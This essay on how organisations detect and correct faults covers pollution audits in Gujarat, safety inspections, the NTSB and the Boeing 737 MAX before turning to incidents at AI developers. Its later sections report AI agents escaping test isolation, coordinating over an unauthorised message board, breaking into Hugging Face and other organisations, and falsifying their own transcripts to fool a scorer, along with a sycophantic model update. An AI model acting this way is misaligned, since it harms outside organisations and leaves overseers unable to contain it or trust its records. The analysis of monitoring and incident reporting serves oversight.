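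Managers who follow the headlines can neglect more serious faults. A company has a limited number of engineers, and while they are working on a harmless fault that looks frightening in a photograph, they can't work on a worse one that is harder to photograph.

### Correction or concealment

An organisation that fears criticism can fix the fault or hide it, and the choice depends partly on which costs less. Suppose a new handle would cost the kettle company $2 million, while a newspaper story about the old one would cost it $10 million in lost sales. If the managers put the chance of a story at 10%, the expected loss is $1 million, and a company that cared only about money would keep the old handle. At 30%, the expected loss is $3 million, so the same company would replace the handle.

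Harsher criticism does not necessarily help, because it also makes secrecy more valuable. If secrecy cuts the chance of a news story from 30% to 5%, it saves the company an expected $2.5 million when the story would cost $10 million, and $5 million when it would cost $20 million. Critics who want a fault corrected therefore have to make it hard to hide, usually by having their own source of evidence, such as OSHA's inspectors or Project Zero's ability to test patches. When an organisation supplies the evidence itself, as a hospital does when it reports its own errors, harsh publicity is more likely to reduce reporting than to reduce errors.

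Uber tried to use its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, to hide a data theft. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers. The company paid them $100,000 through the programme and had them sign confidentiality agreements, which made the theft look like ordinary security research. New managers disclosed the theft a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted the former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation. A bounty gives researchers a reason to report a flaw, but if it also requires them to stay silent indefinitely, the company can leave the flaw unfixed. Project Zero's disclosure deadline prevents this because the vendor cannot pay to extend it.

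Criticism is also more likely to lead to a correction when it names a particular fault that the organisation can fix. A software vendor knows what to do when it receives a detailed report of a security flaw and has 90 days before the flaw is made public. A surgeon with a high death rate may not know what caused it, but can lower it by avoiding high-risk patients. Organisations are also more likely to correct faults when they are rewarded for doing so. If newspapers treat a company that recalls its kettles as harshly as one that hid the problem, other companies will have less reason to announce a recall.

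## What makes an outside reviewer able to find and report faults?

A journalist who writes about the kettle company's plastic has to rely on whatever evidence reaches the newspaper. An outside reviewer can go into the factory and test the plastic, but the company usually decides who comes in and often pays for the visit. A laboratory that hopes for another contract next year could lose the company as a customer if it reports a bad result. Financial auditors, credit-rating agencies and food-safety inspectors often have the same conflict of interest.

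### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on how this conflict affects reviewers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. A 1996 court order there requires factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit each year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the ordinary system, in which each factory chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee. The auditor was supposed to visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator.

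The ordinary system had strict rules on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work. But auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At these prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

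Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
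3. Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits that usually took place within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Even a few re-checks can make cheating risky. If each factory had an independent 20% chance of a re-check, an auditor who invented readings at ten factories would have an 89% chance of at least one re-check (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

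Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also re-checked factories in the ordinary system, whose auditors were not expecting it. Auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Most of their readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The re-checks found that 59% of the factories were over the limit.

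The table shows the results for all pollutants together.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 56% |
| New | 67% | 62% |

The gap between auditors' findings and the re-checks fell by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. This suggests that the gap did not shrink simply because more honest auditors joined the new system.

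About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the comparison factories, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes as a 28% reduction. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty comparison factories. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

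The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for these factories. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit was therefore unlikely to face a harsh penalty after an honest audit.

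The experiment had too few factories to test each of the four changes separately, so it cannot show which mattered most. The changes also depend on each other. An auditor could pass a higher fee back to the factory as a kickback if nobody re-checked the readings. Re-checks would do less if factories could still choose the most lenient auditor, and an auditor assigned at random still needs a fee that covers the work. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since reported pollution in the new system jumped when the bonus began, but something else could have changed at the same time.

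According to J-PAL, Gujarat began using software in 2015 to assign auditors to factories at random across the state, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a factory. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might weaken over time, for example if auditors and re-checkers began to collude.

### Random safety inspections

The Gujarat auditors could only report what they found, whereas government safety inspectors can also impose fines. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous Californian industries that the state's safety agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar workplaces it had not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced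 employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

The inspection study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own logs, because inspectors often make a company keep better records, and a safer workplace can then appear to have more injuries. Similarly, well-led hospital units in Edmondson's study appeared to make more errors because they reported more of them.

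Levine told Congress in 2012 that the study was a randomised controlled trial. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and disagreed, because the researchers did not have the list from which the inspecting agency had drawn its inspections and had to choose the comparison group themselves. The department rated the evidence as moderate. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true reduction in injuries could be anywhere from about 2% to more than 15%.

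The same team later studied federal inspections, this time with a randomised comparison. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that, among 13,251 workplaces, those chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries than the others over about four years. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). But only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and 24% of the others were inspected later, which would make inspections look less effective than they were. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied the same programme over five years and estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%.

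A federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Using Arnold Ventures' more cautious estimate of 0.8 injuries avoided per inspection, OSHA spent about $4,250 for each injury avoided, excluding anything employers spent on improvements.

These studies suggest that outside checks can reduce harm as well as produce reports, but they compare inspections with no inspections, so they don't show how much the inspectors' independence mattered. Random selection stops employers from predicting a visit and officials from sparing their friends, but it sends inspectors to many workplaces that don't need them. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most. A regulator could choose most of its inspections this way and keep some random ones to find dangers it failed to predict.

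### Investigators who cannot give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, pipelines and water. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the FAA. An accident may reveal that the regulator wrote a bad rule or failed to enforce a good one, so investigators in the same department might have to criticise their own superiors. According to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*, Congress made the board a separate agency in 1974 for this reason.

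An NTSB investigation works as follows:

1. Investigators collect the evidence. The law lets them examine wreckage, impound evidence and use the cockpit voice and flight data recorders, according to PolicyRisk.
2. The board decides on the probable cause and publishes a report.
3. It recommends changes to whoever could make them, such as the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer.
4. The recipient decides whether to act. The Department of Transportation has to reply within 90 days, but it can refuse.

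The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had made about 14,500 recommendations to 2,500 recipients by 2017, and they had adopted 80% of them, according to AIN's *NTSB marks 50th anniversary* (2017). That is a high rate for an agency that cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. One likely reason is that recipients would be embarrassed to have refused a published recommendation if the same kind of accident happened again.

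However, the adoption rate is a poor measure of the board's influence. It gives a new warning label the same weight as a redesigned fuel tank, and a board that wanted a higher rate could recommend only easy changes. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) lists rates between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Rates this steady are probably running totals, which would make a bad year hard to see.

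The rate also doesn't show how long people remained in danger before a recipient acted. The Arnolt Center's journalistic investigation *Up in the Air* found that important aviation recommendations had waited years because of costs and competing priorities. Lawrence Journal-World's *Transportation safety board urges changes but can't require them* attributes such delays to money, politics and the limits of existing technology. Some delays may be reasonable, because the board's job is to prevent accidents, while a regulator also has to consider whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

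### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US system for approving new aircraft has relied heavily on the company under review. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated part of this work to manufacturers' employees, who check designs on its behalf. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the company chose and paid these employees, and the FAA supervised them. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

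In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. In an earlier simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA or its customers, and that no rule required it to.

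Business Jet Traveler also describes several cases in which Boeing's representatives did not give the FAA safety information. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the design did not change enough to address them. The representative had the information and apparently recognised its importance, so the failure was not due to ignorance or a lack of skill. Warning the FAA was part of the representative's job, but it would have meant going outside the employer's chain of command.

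The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on faulty technical assumptions, Boeing managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Democrats are generally more sympathetic to regulation than Republicans. But later that year Congress passed a bipartisan law requiring the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects to do certification work on the agency's behalf.

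Letting a manufacturer's engineers do some of the regulator's checking has practical advantages. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, which would have needed many more experts to check every part itself. American airlines had also flown for years with very few fatal accidents while the FAA delegated much of its checking. The 737 MAX is therefore a stronger argument against letting the company control what the regulator hears than against letting the company's engineers do the checks.

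### Five tests of a review

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any review:

1. **Who selects the reviewer?** An organisation that can choose its reviewer has a reason to choose a lenient one, and reviewers soon learn that leniency brings in work.
2. **Who pays?** The organisation under review can provide the money, as long as it cannot change the amount or withhold it after a bad report. Factories still pay for audits under Gujarat's reformed system, but at a fixed price. NASA's safety staff lacked this protection before the Columbia accident.
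3. **What may the reviewer see?** Factories in both of Gujarat's systems knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day. Only the re-checks were unannounced.
4. **Who controls publication?** If the organisation can block or edit the report, outsiders may never learn about the faults it does not want to fix.
5. **Who checks that faults were fixed?** If nobody does, the organisation can accept every finding and change nothing.

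| Test | Gujarat's ordinary audits | The Gujarat experiment | NTSB | 737 MAX certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selects the reviewer | The factory | A random draw | The law assigns the NTSB | Boeing |
| Pays | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Taxpayers | Boeing |
| Access | Visits on agreed dates | The same, plus unannounced re-checks | Wreckage, recorders and other evidence | Extensive for Boeing's representatives, much less for the FAA |
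| Controls the report | The auditor sends it to the factory and regulator | The same | The NTSB publishes it | Boeing's staff largely decided what reached the FAA |
| Checks the fix | The regulator, which made little use of the reports | The regulator, mainly for the worst polluters | The NTSB tracks replies but cannot compel action | Largely Boeing's staff, under FAA supervision |

The evidence for the five tests is uneven. An experiment in Gujarat supports changing how reviewers are selected and paid together, along with re-checks. The case for independent publication rests on examples such as the NTSB. The evidence for the fifth test is the pattern of penalties in Gujarat, where the factories that cleaned up were the ones with the most to fear from the regulator.

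The fifth test is easy to overlook because the review seems finished once the report is out. Manufacturers in Gujarat asked a court to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator had never done anything with the reports. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the regulator to put the reports to "meaningful use" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2016). The regulator had ignored the reports because it did not believe them, but it had also done little to make them more believable. Both the auditors and the officials could therefore treat the audit as a formality.

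India's government has since introduced national rules that address some of these problems. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains that the rules assign auditors at random but do not require anyone to publish the audits. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, but only with written reasons and approval from a senior civil servant. This could correct a dishonest auditor, but it could also let an official overrule an honest one without the public knowing. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) adds that the state pollution boards have limited capacity to punish offenders. The rules therefore improve how auditors are selected but remain weak on publication and follow-up. At the end of December 2025, four months after issuing the rules, the Ministry of Environment,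 Forest and Climate Change was still choosing an agency to run the scheme.

### Does independence cost expertise?

An outsider may be too unfamiliar with an organisation to find its faults. The people who know most about an aircraft or a bank's accounts often work for the company, used to work for it or hope to do so. Assigning reviewers at random can make this unfamiliarity worse if they get a new client each year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where a reviewer needs time to learn about the client, as a financial auditor does.

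Another solution is to use the company's experts without letting them decide the outcome. The NTSB had only about 430 staff in 2017, according to FleetOwner's *NTSB celebrates 50 years of saving lives*, and was investigating about 1,600 aviation accidents and incidents a year. It lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts of an accident. Boeing's engineers, for example, can explain how a part works, but the board decides the cause.

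The need for expert judgement also limits how far the Gujarat results apply elsewhere. Two competent people who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, so the regulator can tell which auditors are accurate and pay them more. There is no comparable standard for judging whether pilots will understand new software, so two honest experts could disagree. A bonus for agreeing with whoever re-checks their work might teach reviewers to give the conventional answer. Random assignment and a fixed fee would still remove the incentive to please the client, but they would not reveal which expert was right.

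The problem matters for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside AI developers, because much of their work is judgement rather than measurement.

### Does access lead to capture?

Reviewers who work inside an organisation for a long time may come to share its assumptions, or avoid criticising people they will have to work with again. This is a form of capture, in which a reviewer starts to serve the organisation under review. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others arguing that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

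The audit firms that worked under both of Gujarat's systems reported more pollution as soon as the incentives changed, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. But these auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory. An assessor who sits beside the same engineers for a year may form an attachment to them that no change in payment would remove.

Rotating reviewers is a common remedy, but it did not prevent false reports in Gujarat, where the ordinary system limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at a factory. If the factory chooses the next auditor, firms still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Rotation also means losing what the reviewer has learned. An organisation could instead keep an experienced reviewer and have someone else re-check a sample of the work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

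Even a legally separate agency can depend on the people it may need to criticise. The Arnolt Center reports that the NTSB's limited budget makes it work closely with the FAA on investigations. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, defended this arrangement by arguing that the two agencies reach better answers together. He may be right about most accidents, but the arrangement is awkward when the FAA's decisions contributed to the accident.

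### What is a clean report worth?

A report that finds nothing wrong can make people less careful. Airlines bought the 737 MAX and passengers boarded it partly because the FAA had approved it. Without that approval, some of them would have asked more questions.

The Gujarat figures show that a clean report can be weak evidence of compliance. In the ordinary system, 56% of all readings were actually within the limit, but auditors passed 85% of all readings, so a passing reading was correct at most 66% of the time (56 divided by 85). A buyer who relied on one would have known only slightly more than someone who knew the industry average. In the new system, a passing reading could be correct up to 92% of the time (62 divided by 67).

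False confidence did less damage in Gujarat than it might have, because the regulator already distrusted the audits. False confidence is more dangerous when the reviewer has a good reputation and the client can publicly cite the reviewer's name. Such a client gains more from a lenient review than a factory whose report nobody believes.

Even an honest and accurate report covers only what the reviewer examined. If a laboratory tests the kettle company's new plastic for strength and passes it, customers may conclude that the kettle is safe, although the laboratory never tested the steam. The company could then mislead customers by advertising the result, without saying anything false. A reviewer can make this harder by listing, near the start of the report, the tests it did not do and the documents it requested but did not receive.

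## How have frontier AI developers found out about their own failures?

AI developers test their models before release, but they also learn about faults from users, outside testers and the organisations that their models harm. Since 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have published unusually detailed accounts of several failures. This section compares four of them.

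| Case | Who noticed first | How long the developer took to know | Who told the public | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An over-agreeable ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Some of OpenAI's testers, before launch | About three days from the start of the release | OpenAI | OpenAI withdrew the update and let testers' concerns block a launch |
| Degraded answers from Claude, August 2025 | Users | About three weeks to open an investigation | Users, then Anthropic | Anthropic fixed three bugs and made its tests more sensitive |
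| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, though OpenAI staff had seen earlier warning signs | Nine days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI paused some training and changed its rules for handling alerts |
| Break-ins by Claude at three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | Anthropic | Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests, then paused some training |

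A developer may take a while to tell anyone about a failure it has discovered. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to Australia on 10 September. Google confirmed a May 2026 incident only after the press reported it.

### Testers who thought something was off

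On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it got through the company's checks. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

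OpenAI relied on the quantitative results. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The user trial was a weaker check than it looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its trials judge new models partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win users' approval would do well in them. The testers relied on different evidence, which made their unease, though vague, more valuable than another favourable trial result.

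OpenAI then decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement. This was double-loop learning in the looser sense, because it changed the rule about what counts as evidence. NASA had no such rule on the evening before Challenger's launch, when engineers had little more than a strong suspicion. OpenAI does not say how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so it is hard to tell how many good launches the new rule would delay.

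### Users who complained for weeks

Users began complaining about Claude's answers in early August 2025. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and found three bugs, the first dating from 5 August. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), that bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

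The early complaints were hard to tell apart from the usual ones. Suppose users normally complain about 2% of answers, and about half of the answers that a bug has spoiled. A bug that affects 0.8% of answers would raise the complaint rate to about 2.4%, which could easily be normal weekly variation. If the bug affected 16% of answers, the rate would rise to almost 10%, which would be hard to miss.

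Anthropic's own tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. A developer that read every conversation would find faults sooner, but many users would reasonably object.

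Anthropic issued a public notice on 9 September, five weeks after the first bug appeared (Willison, 2025). On 12 September, it announced on its status page that it had identified the causes and put fixes in place (*Model output quality*, 2025). It has since developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said that it would run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

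### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking skills, after getting out of an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* give this sequence:

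- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board to communicate with other agents. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they should have had no access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI removed their access and rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
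- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced the breach.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19–20 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and it found evidence connecting them to the breach.
- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.

Before its announcement, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had worked out that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI had the best chance of recognising the agent as its own, but took four days to do so.

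People at OpenAI had observed the problem about seven weeks before the breach, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. On-call staff had connected the board to the test eight days earlier. OpenAI therefore made a single-loop correction. It blocked the route the agents had used but did not ask why agents that were supposed to be working alone had started working together. By 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

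The decision on 27 June is easier to defend than it looks in hindsight. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to try to break into things, so the on-call staff probably expected to see suspicious activity. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But the staff had also seen the notes that agents were passing to each other, which were not part of the test.

OpenAI's two accounts, published the same day, differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI says in the technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the shorter post that they "should have". The shorter post also leaves out the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported the alert near the top, which helped publicise a detail that readers of OpenAI's summary would have missed. Axios also reported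 that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI.

### What METR's inquiry added

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report.

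METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR also interpreted the agents' motives differently. In the technical report, OpenAI says that the agents were searching online for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many agents had impossible tasks and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI mentions this belief in its shorter post, so the two organisations disagree mostly about emphasis, but the disagreement affects the remedy. Hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that already has an answer and is trying to fool the scorer.

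METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. This was the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on those records, because an investigator has to assume that a transcript shows what the agent did. If agents get better at falsifying records, developers will need ones that the agents can't alter.

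The inquiry was only partly independent. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. It also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had included more than 100. METR said that, apart from redactions it had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

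METR also acknowledged that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. Its investigators still raised questions about gaps in the data. In response, OpenAI, which had planned a two-day visit, invited them back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts.

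The inquiry covered what the agents did, but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned remedies, and the events of May were outside the agreed dates. The only detailed account of why people at OpenAI missed the warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing this. An outsider would probably learn more about it from interviewing the on-call staff than from reading more transcripts. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data.

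### Break-ins that nobody had looked for

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It found signs of a problem that day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that supplied the test environments. Claude was told it had no internet access when it did, and it mostly treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

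The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months but found it in roughly a day once it looked, so the delay came from not looking. It searched 141,006 test runs and found six that involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading a few transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed them.

The victims did not raise the alarm either. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. In one of the three cases, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real computers, including one at a security company that scans software for such threats.

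OpenAI's disclosure was probably more useful to Anthropic than any internal report would have been, because Anthropic learned from it what to search for. After the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. Similarly, heart surgeons seemed to learn more from colleagues' failures than from their own. When a developer keeps a failure secret, its competitors can't learn from it.

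Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July it described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning that the main fault lay in the test set-up, not the model's inclinations. In a later assessment, it wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The later view may also reflect a separate case, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude internet access for a test. The institute reported on 4 August that Claude had taken unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the access was deliberate, a misconfigured environment could not explain those actions.

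### Pauses and other corrections

Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that OpenAI paused training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that Anthropic paused training for several weeks on unreleased models. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. These pauses delayed companies that are in a race with each other, which makes them stronger evidence of concern than a promise to improve. They do not show that the underlying problem is solved, since a company can repair one weakness and resume training.

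OpenAI's new rule for alerts may matter more in the long run. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, the company expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that it was safe to continue. The Columbia accident investigators had criticised NASA for similarly requiring proof of danger instead of proof of safety.

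The rule only works if the monitors raise an alert. OpenAI already had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. It now requires this monitoring whenever its most capable models use tools in training or testing. According to OpenAI, the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but it is a favourable test because OpenAI had improved the monitoring knowing what the agents had done, and the next failure may look different.

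Anthropic moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and introduced new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It also added a test of how a model behaves in a deliberately misconfigured environment with no legitimate solution. Repairing the faulty environment was a single-loop correction. The new test goes further, because Anthropic no longer assumes that a model will behave well as long as the environment works.

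### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the European Union, the AI Act requires such developers to report serious incidents to the European AI Office, and a code of practice gives the deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code. Meta has not, but it still has to show that it complies with the Act. The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. METR summarises the deadlines as follows:

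| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | An imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from unauthorised access to the files that make it up; a catastrophic risk that becomes real; a model that deceptively gets around its developer's controls | 15 days |
| EU | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
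| EU | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in particular ways, such as through an autonomous cyberattack. Under the EU code, a developer must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must explain the root cause and the corrective measures. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours.

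The break-in at Hugging Face fits the EU's category of a serious cybersecurity breach fairly well. Whether it was reportable in California is less clear, because nobody died. OpenAI's duty to report it there would probably depend on whether the agents had used deception to get around the company's controls. The falsified transcripts are evidence that they did, although the agents were mainly trying to deceive a scorer. The over-agreeable version of GPT-4o and the bugs in Claude would probably not have been reportable in California even if SB 53 had been in force.

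The public sees little of this reporting. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model, but it exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of the incident reports that does not identify the companies. The EU code does not require anyone to publish incident reports. Confidentiality can make people more candid, but NASA's confidential aviation reporting system still publishes individual reports. Anthropic could not have learned what to search for from an annual total.

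Outside these rules, American developers have few duties to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused harm. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no broad federal law requires it. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and state laws cover leaks of personal data. A near miss in a laboratory may fall under none of these requirements. Members of Congress have proposed requiring developers to report dangerous behaviour early, such as a model trying to evade human oversight.

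Reporting deadlines also don't make developers look for failures, because under both sets of rules the deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic could therefore have reported an April break-in in August and still met a 15-day deadline.

### Failures that nobody noticed

The known cases are a poor guide to how often AI developers fail, because a failure has to be noticed and disclosed before anyone can study it. OpenAI and Anthropic appear most often here partly because they have published so much about their mistakes. As in Edmondson's hospital study, a clean record may mean that a developer is safer or that it has not looked for failures. The Decoder reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, but that count also leaves out failures that nobody noticed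 or disclosed.

Some failures have no victim to report them. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. In an August 2026 report, it disclosed that these filters had not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of conversations at 133 million. A contractor whose conversation went normally would have had no reason to suspect that a filter was missing. Most news coverage of the report led with its new estimate of the risk from misaligned models, so the disclosure got little attention.

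A developer can estimate how many incidents it is missing by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 of these were found by both. The second team has found half of the first team's incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same things, as they probably will if they use the same monitoring software. It also leaves out anything the records don't show, such as an action that an agent has removed from its own transcript.

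## Can employees of AI developers raise an alarm safely?

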